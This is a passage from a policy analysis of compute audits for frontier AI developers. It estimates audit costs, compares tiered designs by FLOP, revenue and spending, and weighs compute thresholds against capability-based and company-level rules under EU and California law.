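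The audits would also take few hours in total. At 300 to 2,140 hours per audit, the low and high estimates, auditing 12 developers would take between 3,600 and about 25,700 hours a year, or two to 15 people working full time. Auditing 35 developers, the middle figure for 2028, would take six to 44 full-time people. Auditing 12 would cost between $1.4 million and $22 million a year. Administration for the carbon market's installations costs about €205 million, based on the cost formula used for them.

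Total cost is therefore a weak argument against compute audits at either of the thresholds now in law. But having so few developers to audit could make auditors less independent. An emissions verifier that loses one factory still has many other clients. If three audit firms shared 12 developers equally, each would have four clients, and losing OpenAI or Google could cost a firm a quarter of its income or more. That would give the firm a strong reason to avoid a dispute over whether a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP or 1.1 × 10^25. Setting up an accreditation body for so few firms could also be expensive relative to the audits, especially if each country wanted its own.

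## How audit duties could scale with training compute

An auditor needs about as long to check a simple training run of 10^26 FLOP as a simple run of 10^25, so audit duties will grow with training compute only if legislators require it. They have reason to do so, because a flat fee burdens the smallest developers most, just as verification fees burden small factories most, and because the largest developers have the most chips on which to hide a run.

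The table applies five designs to three hypothetical developers. The start-up has little revenue and rented chips for a single run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The giant has billions in revenue, and its largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The distiller also has billions in revenue, but its largest run took only 8 × 10^24 FLOP because it trained a small model on the outputs of another firm's larger model, a technique called distillation.

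| Design | Start-up, 1.2 × 10^25 | Giant, 5 × 10^26 | Distiller, 8 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same audit for everyone above 10^25 | Full audit | Full audit | Nothing |
| Tiers by FLOP | Light check | Full audit | Declaration only |
| Tiers by revenue, full audit above $500 million | Light check | Full audit | Full audit |
| Audit above a tenth of the largest current run | Nothing | Full audit | Nothing |
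| Closer checks only near 10^25 | Full audit | Declaration only | Full audit |

### Five designs

The uniform audit is the easiest to write into law, but it burdens the start-up more than the giant. At the low estimate of $112,500, it would add about 0.7 per cent to the start-up's chip rental of $17 million and less than 0.02 per cent to the giant's $694 million. It does not cover the distiller. Companies close to the threshold can also dispute definitions. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether compute should count twice when a failed run restarts from a saved copy, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. They warn that developers may exploit such questions to keep a model just below the threshold, and that different states may answer them differently.

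Tiers based on FLOP replace one large increase in duties with several smaller ones. Some proposed international AI agreements already use them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. Those of Miotti and Aguirre would license or monitor training runs above 10^25 FLOP and prohibit runs above 10^27. One by Scher would start monitoring at 10^22 and prohibit at 10^24, with a separate limit of 10^23 on post-training. The monitoring and prohibition thresholds each differ by a factor of a thousand between these schemes, so expert opinion offers little guidance on where the tiers should go. Under any of them the burden rises with the size of the run, and the distiller faces only the duties that its own compute triggers. A developer could try to get into a lower tier by training two half-sized models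 and merging them, although the Commission's counting rules already add their compute together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law target companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI models. The burden would then fall only on rich firms, including those that distill models. A spending test would also cover a start-up that has raised billions but sells nothing, which a revenue test would miss.

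A test of total compute, meaning all the chip-hours a company uses in a year, would suit auditors best. The owners of the largest chip fleets need the closest checks, because a hidden run would take up a smaller share of their chip-hours. A company could get around any of these tests by splitting into several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related firms as one, and that a sham split would be obvious among so few companies.

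A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run exempts everyone but the leading developers, but as the largest run grows, it can exempt a model that is no less dangerous than when the rule first covered it. The leading developer could also raise the threshold by overstating its largest run. If it reported a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP as 10^27, the threshold would double from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and some of its own smaller models might become exempt along with its rivals'.

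Checking only the reports near a threshold makes sense if the purpose of an audit is to put each model on the correct side of a line:

value of a check = chance that the true figure is on the other side × benefit of applying the right duties

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the distiller's true total is above 10^25. A $112,500 audit is then worthwhile if applying the EU's duties to that model would do at least $2.25 million of good. The giant's figure would have to be fifty times too high for an audit to change its duties. If the chance of that is one in a million, the same audit would have to do more than $100 billion of good to be worthwhile.

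The drawback is that the burden falls on developers near the threshold. At 10^25 FLOP those are mostly smaller firms such as Inflection and Mistral, while OpenAI and Google are well above it. The design also detects small underreports better than large ones. If a developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 4 × 10^24, its report would be too far below the threshold to trigger a check, so the regulator would also need to audit some low reports at random.

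A wider zone of doubt around each threshold would put many more models under the closer check. The Commission's 30 per cent tolerance leaves a zone that covers about 27 per cent of a tenfold range on a logarithmic scale. Kumar and Manning forecast about 15 new models a year in each tenfold range, so about four would fall in that zone. If the zone reached a factor of three either side of the threshold, it would contain about 14. With thresholds ten times apart, zones that wide would almost touch, and nearly every model would get the closer check.

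### A worked schedule

The schedule below uses tiers by FLOP, with four kinds of duty:

- **Self-declaration.** The developer files its compute total, the four inputs behind it and its method, and an executive signs the form. The EU already requires something similar above 10^25 FLOP. Developers' notifications must include the estimate and how they reached it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*.
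- **Desk review.** An outside auditor compares the declaration with copies of the cloud invoices, job records and electricity bills, and repeats the calculation.
- **Records audit.** The auditor also gets access to the developer's systems, samples the utilisation logs and traces post-training and synthetic data.
- **On-site audit.** The auditor also visits each cluster and covers all of the developer's runs that year.

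The hours are assumptions. The rental price, chip speed, utilisation and hourly rates are the same as in the earlier cost estimates. Auditors cost $300 an hour and the developer's staff $150 in the first three tiers, rising to $500 and $250 in the last.

| Training compute | Duty | Auditor hours | Staff hours | Cost | Chip rental | Share of rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Self-declaration | 0 | 20 | $3,000 | $1.4 million | 0.2% |
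| 10^25 FLOP | Desk review | 60 | 60 | $27,000 | $14 million | 0.2% |
| 10^26 FLOP | Records audit | 400 | 200 | $150,000 | $139 million | 0.1% |
| 10^27 FLOP | On-site audit | 2,380 | 2,380 | $1,985,000 | $1.4 billion | 0.1% |

The records audit estimate assumes one run on two clusters from two suppliers, followed by four post-training stages. The on-site audit estimate starts with the 2,140 hours from the earlier high estimate and adds 240 hours for visits, enough for two auditors to spend three days at each of five clusters, plus $200,000 for a secure room and equipment. Assigning all of this to one run overstates that run's share, because the audit also covers the developer's smaller runs.

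California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, provides a rough check on the rental figures. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost at least $100 million in compute, fairly close to the $139 million in the table.

Each duty costs between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of the rental, but that narrow range depends on the hours assumed. A desk review that took three times as long would cost 0.6 per cent of a 10^25 run. If every developer had the same $112,500 audit, the share would fall from 8 per cent at 10^24 to less than 0.01 per cent at 10^27.

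If the schedule's tiers begin exactly at the legal thresholds, a developer could report a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP as 9 × 10^24, which would take the model out of the EU's systemic-risk duties and put it in the tier where no outsider checks the report. Starting each outside check at a third of the legal threshold would help. The desk review would begin at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, where it would cost about 0.6 per cent of the rental, and the records audit at 3.3 × 10^25, where it would cost about 0.3 per cent. California's carbon market likewise requires reports from sites too small to need allowances. A developer could still escape by understating its compute more than threefold, but an understatement that large would be easier to detect from an electricity bill.

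### Finding auditors that rivals will trust

If the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, Kumar and Manning's rate puts about 15 new models a year in each of the schedule's two middle tiers. Under the original schedule, desk reviews and records audits of these models would take 6,900 auditor hours, and on-site audits of three developers would add 7,140. Together, that is about 14,000 hours, or eight people working full time, and would cost the developers about $8.6 million a year. Even this estimate is probably too high because, judging by public evidence, there are fewer runs above 10^26 FLOP than forecast.

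Finding those eight people could be harder than paying them. They would have to understand the records of very large clusters, and rival companies would have to let them in. California's legislators faced this problem when they drafted the state's frontier AI law. One version required independent audits starting in 2030, to give what an analysis for the California Assembly called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. A later Assembly analysis lists the audit requirement among the provisions that legislators removed to address opponents' concerns.

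ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, complains that Europe has too few designated bodies to assess high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring. ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) leaves open whether there will be enough by the time the rules for these systems apply in December 2027. Compute audits would probably draw on some of the same specialists.

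An auditor who has seen several developers' token counts, utilisation and post-training methods knows things that competing developers and foreign intelligence services would like to learn. That is a reason to keep the group of auditors small, although a small group makes each auditor more dependent on its clients. On-site work helps because the records never leave the building.

A regulator could hire the auditors itself, so that they would not depend on the developer for their fee. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, lets the Commission's AI Office appoint independent auditors and recover its supervision costs from companies that break the rules. These powers cover certain AI systems, mainly products that a developer builds on its own model, but not the compute figure for the model itself. Legislators could copy the arrangement for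 that figure.

### Why a FLOP is not like a tonne

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether a bakery or a refinery emits it, so a government that exempts small sites responsible for 4 per cent of emissions gives up control of at most 4 per cent of the damage. The share of training compute that a rule covers does not limit the risk it misses in the same way. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each are not equivalent to one trained with 10^26, and a rule that covers 90 per cent of all training compute could still miss the most dangerous model.

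Distillation, in which a small model gains abilities from a larger one, is one reason training compute can understate what a model can do. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects within months. The Commission lets developers leave the parent model's compute out of a distilled model's total.

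Post-training further weakens the link between compute and capability. When governments first chose compute thresholds, the usual view was that about 99 per cent of training compute went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, industry observers quoted by Ball and Ramakrishnan put post-training's share at 10 to 20 per cent and expected it to rise. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-training compute as a proxy that went wrong, because reinforcement learning and compute used while a model is running have both become more important.

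This creates a gap for companies that build on someone else's model. According to the European Commission, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, it only has to document its changes. Suppose the original developer used 80 units of compute on pre-training, and another company adds a full post-training stage of 20 units. The second company has used a quarter of the original compute, so it has no provider's duties, although its stage may have added the abilities that matter most.

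A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it use more compute on each task, which is called inference scaling. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. In the worked schedule, that reduction would move the model from a records audit to a self-declaration. Ansari found no duty tied to inference in the EU's AI Act, the Biden administration's revoked order or Britain's voluntary code.

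Checking inference would be a much larger job than checking training. A training run ends, but a popular model answers requests from millions of people all day, and monitoring those requests raises privacy problems. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that major providers already run the underlying technology for 15 of them. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

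Regulators could close some of the gap by having developers also declare which larger models supplied training data, how much compute went into post-training, and how much compute the model is allowed to use on a single task. This would take developers only a few more hours, and a regulator could then call in a model whose training total looks harmless. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already includes inference compute among the possible triggers for a developer's own lighter evaluations.

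### Arguments over compute as the trigger

Supporters defend compute thresholds mainly on practical grounds. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that for a given type of model, training compute is strongly correlated with capability and fairly easy to define, measure and verify. Frontier runs cost so much that a high threshold exempts small developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can do such runs, and only once or twice a year. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities.

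Critics reply that training compute correlates too loosely with risk for a law to rely on it. Ansari cites the researcher Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects to thresholds that stay fixed as frontier training runs grow, and to governments' reliance on developers' self-reported figures. Audits would fix the self-reporting problem but would not make compute a better measure of risk.

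Both sides nearly agree that compute should serve as a first filter. Ansari accepts it as a "pre-screen". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the governor's working group on frontier models, advises against using training compute alone and suggests it might work best as an inexpensive way to identify companies that deserve a closer look.

A 10 per cent error in the compute figure hardly matters if compute is only a filter for choosing which models to test, but it matters a lot if the figure alone decides which duties apply. The EU's threshold is closer to a filter, because the Commission can depart from it in either direction. In California the figure decides which duties apply, so accuracy matters more there, even though the state has no compute audit.

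Some critics would replace compute with a direct test of capability. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal AI standards centre develop a definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks. This would cover the distiller if its small model turned out to be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a dangerous test result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to run the test. Compute avoids this problem because a developer has to keep track of its chips anyway.

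The case for rules aimed at companies is that they can cover risks that have little to do with the size of any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. Company-wide rules also avoid having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the list of leading models.

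The working group disagreed and found generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" for now. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for big companies will not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this. A spending threshold would also need checking. Financial auditors already examine company accounts, but someone would still have to decide which salaries and chips count as spending on general AI.

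Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a compromise in which a single model above 10^26 FLOP, or one that cost at least $100 million in compute, would bring the whole company under the rules. That would simplify compute audits considerably, because once an auditor had confirmed that one run met either threshold, the exact size of the company's other runs would no longer affect its status. Auditors could then spend their time on companies that say they have never met either threshold.

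### Relief for smaller developers

Current AI laws already set lighter duties for some developers, mostly based on the size of their business. In California, the duties that apply regardless of revenue are light, according to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The report on each new model needs to include only basic facts, such as its release date, intended uses and supported languages. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally.

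An earlier version of the bill set the revenue line at $100 million, but neither that line nor the later one exempts any developer known to have passed 10^26 FLOP. The legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also noted that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that a new law may then be needed. From 2027, a state agency must review the law's definitions each year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Outsiders can currently verify revenue more easily than training compute.

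The EU's code of practice has two ideas of proportionality that can conflict. One recital ties the degree of scrutiny to a model's systemic risk. Another says that small and medium-sized companies should have simpler ways to comply and may be exempt from some reporting. A company with 100 employees that rents enough chips for a training run above 10^25 FLOP could ask for the lighter treatment, although the law presumes that its model poses systemic risk, as it would for a large company's model.

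The 2026 amendment extended relief to "small mid-caps", which ACT describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation and a quality management system scaled to their size, and they face lower maximum fines. The first two concessions apply to high-risk AI systems. The amendment changed only one paragraph in the chapter on general-purpose models, about monitoring codes of practice, so small model developers gained no relief in that chapter.

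ACT objects to that omission. It also argues that later deadlines don't make compliance cheaper, and cites Commission assessments that put the cost for a single high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros. In comments on the code of practice, ACT asked for predictable timelines and clear documentation requirements. That is reasonable, because a start-up deciding whether to begin a training run needs a published schedule with fixed audit hours for each tier to budget from, rather than a general promise of proportionality.

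Compute audits alone should not burden small developers much. A company able to spend $14 million on chips can afford $27,000 for a desk review, and a university with a 10^24 run would only fill in a form. The other duties triggered by crossing the compute threshold are a bigger concern for small developers. The Future Society estimated that complying with a draft of the AI Act at 10^25 FLOP would cost nearly €1 million, over thirty times the cost of the review.

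Open-weight developers, who publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, also worry that others will modify their models in ways they can't control. The EU's one-third rule helps by placing any new duties on the company that makes the changes. California's definition refers to computing power that the developer itself has used, so a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model would probably not become a frontier developer, even if the original model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

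The Commission's guidelines also include exemptions for free and open-source models that meet transparency conditions, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. These exemptions don't apply to models that pose systemic risk, so the developer of an open-weight model above 10^25 FLOP has the same duties as the developer of a closed one.

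Its audit should be cheaper, however. The number of parameters is public, and if the developer also publishes its token count, anyone can repeat the six-FLOP calculation. A regulator could accept this calculation in place of part of the desk review and have the auditor check only post-training and synthetic data, which the published figures don't cover.
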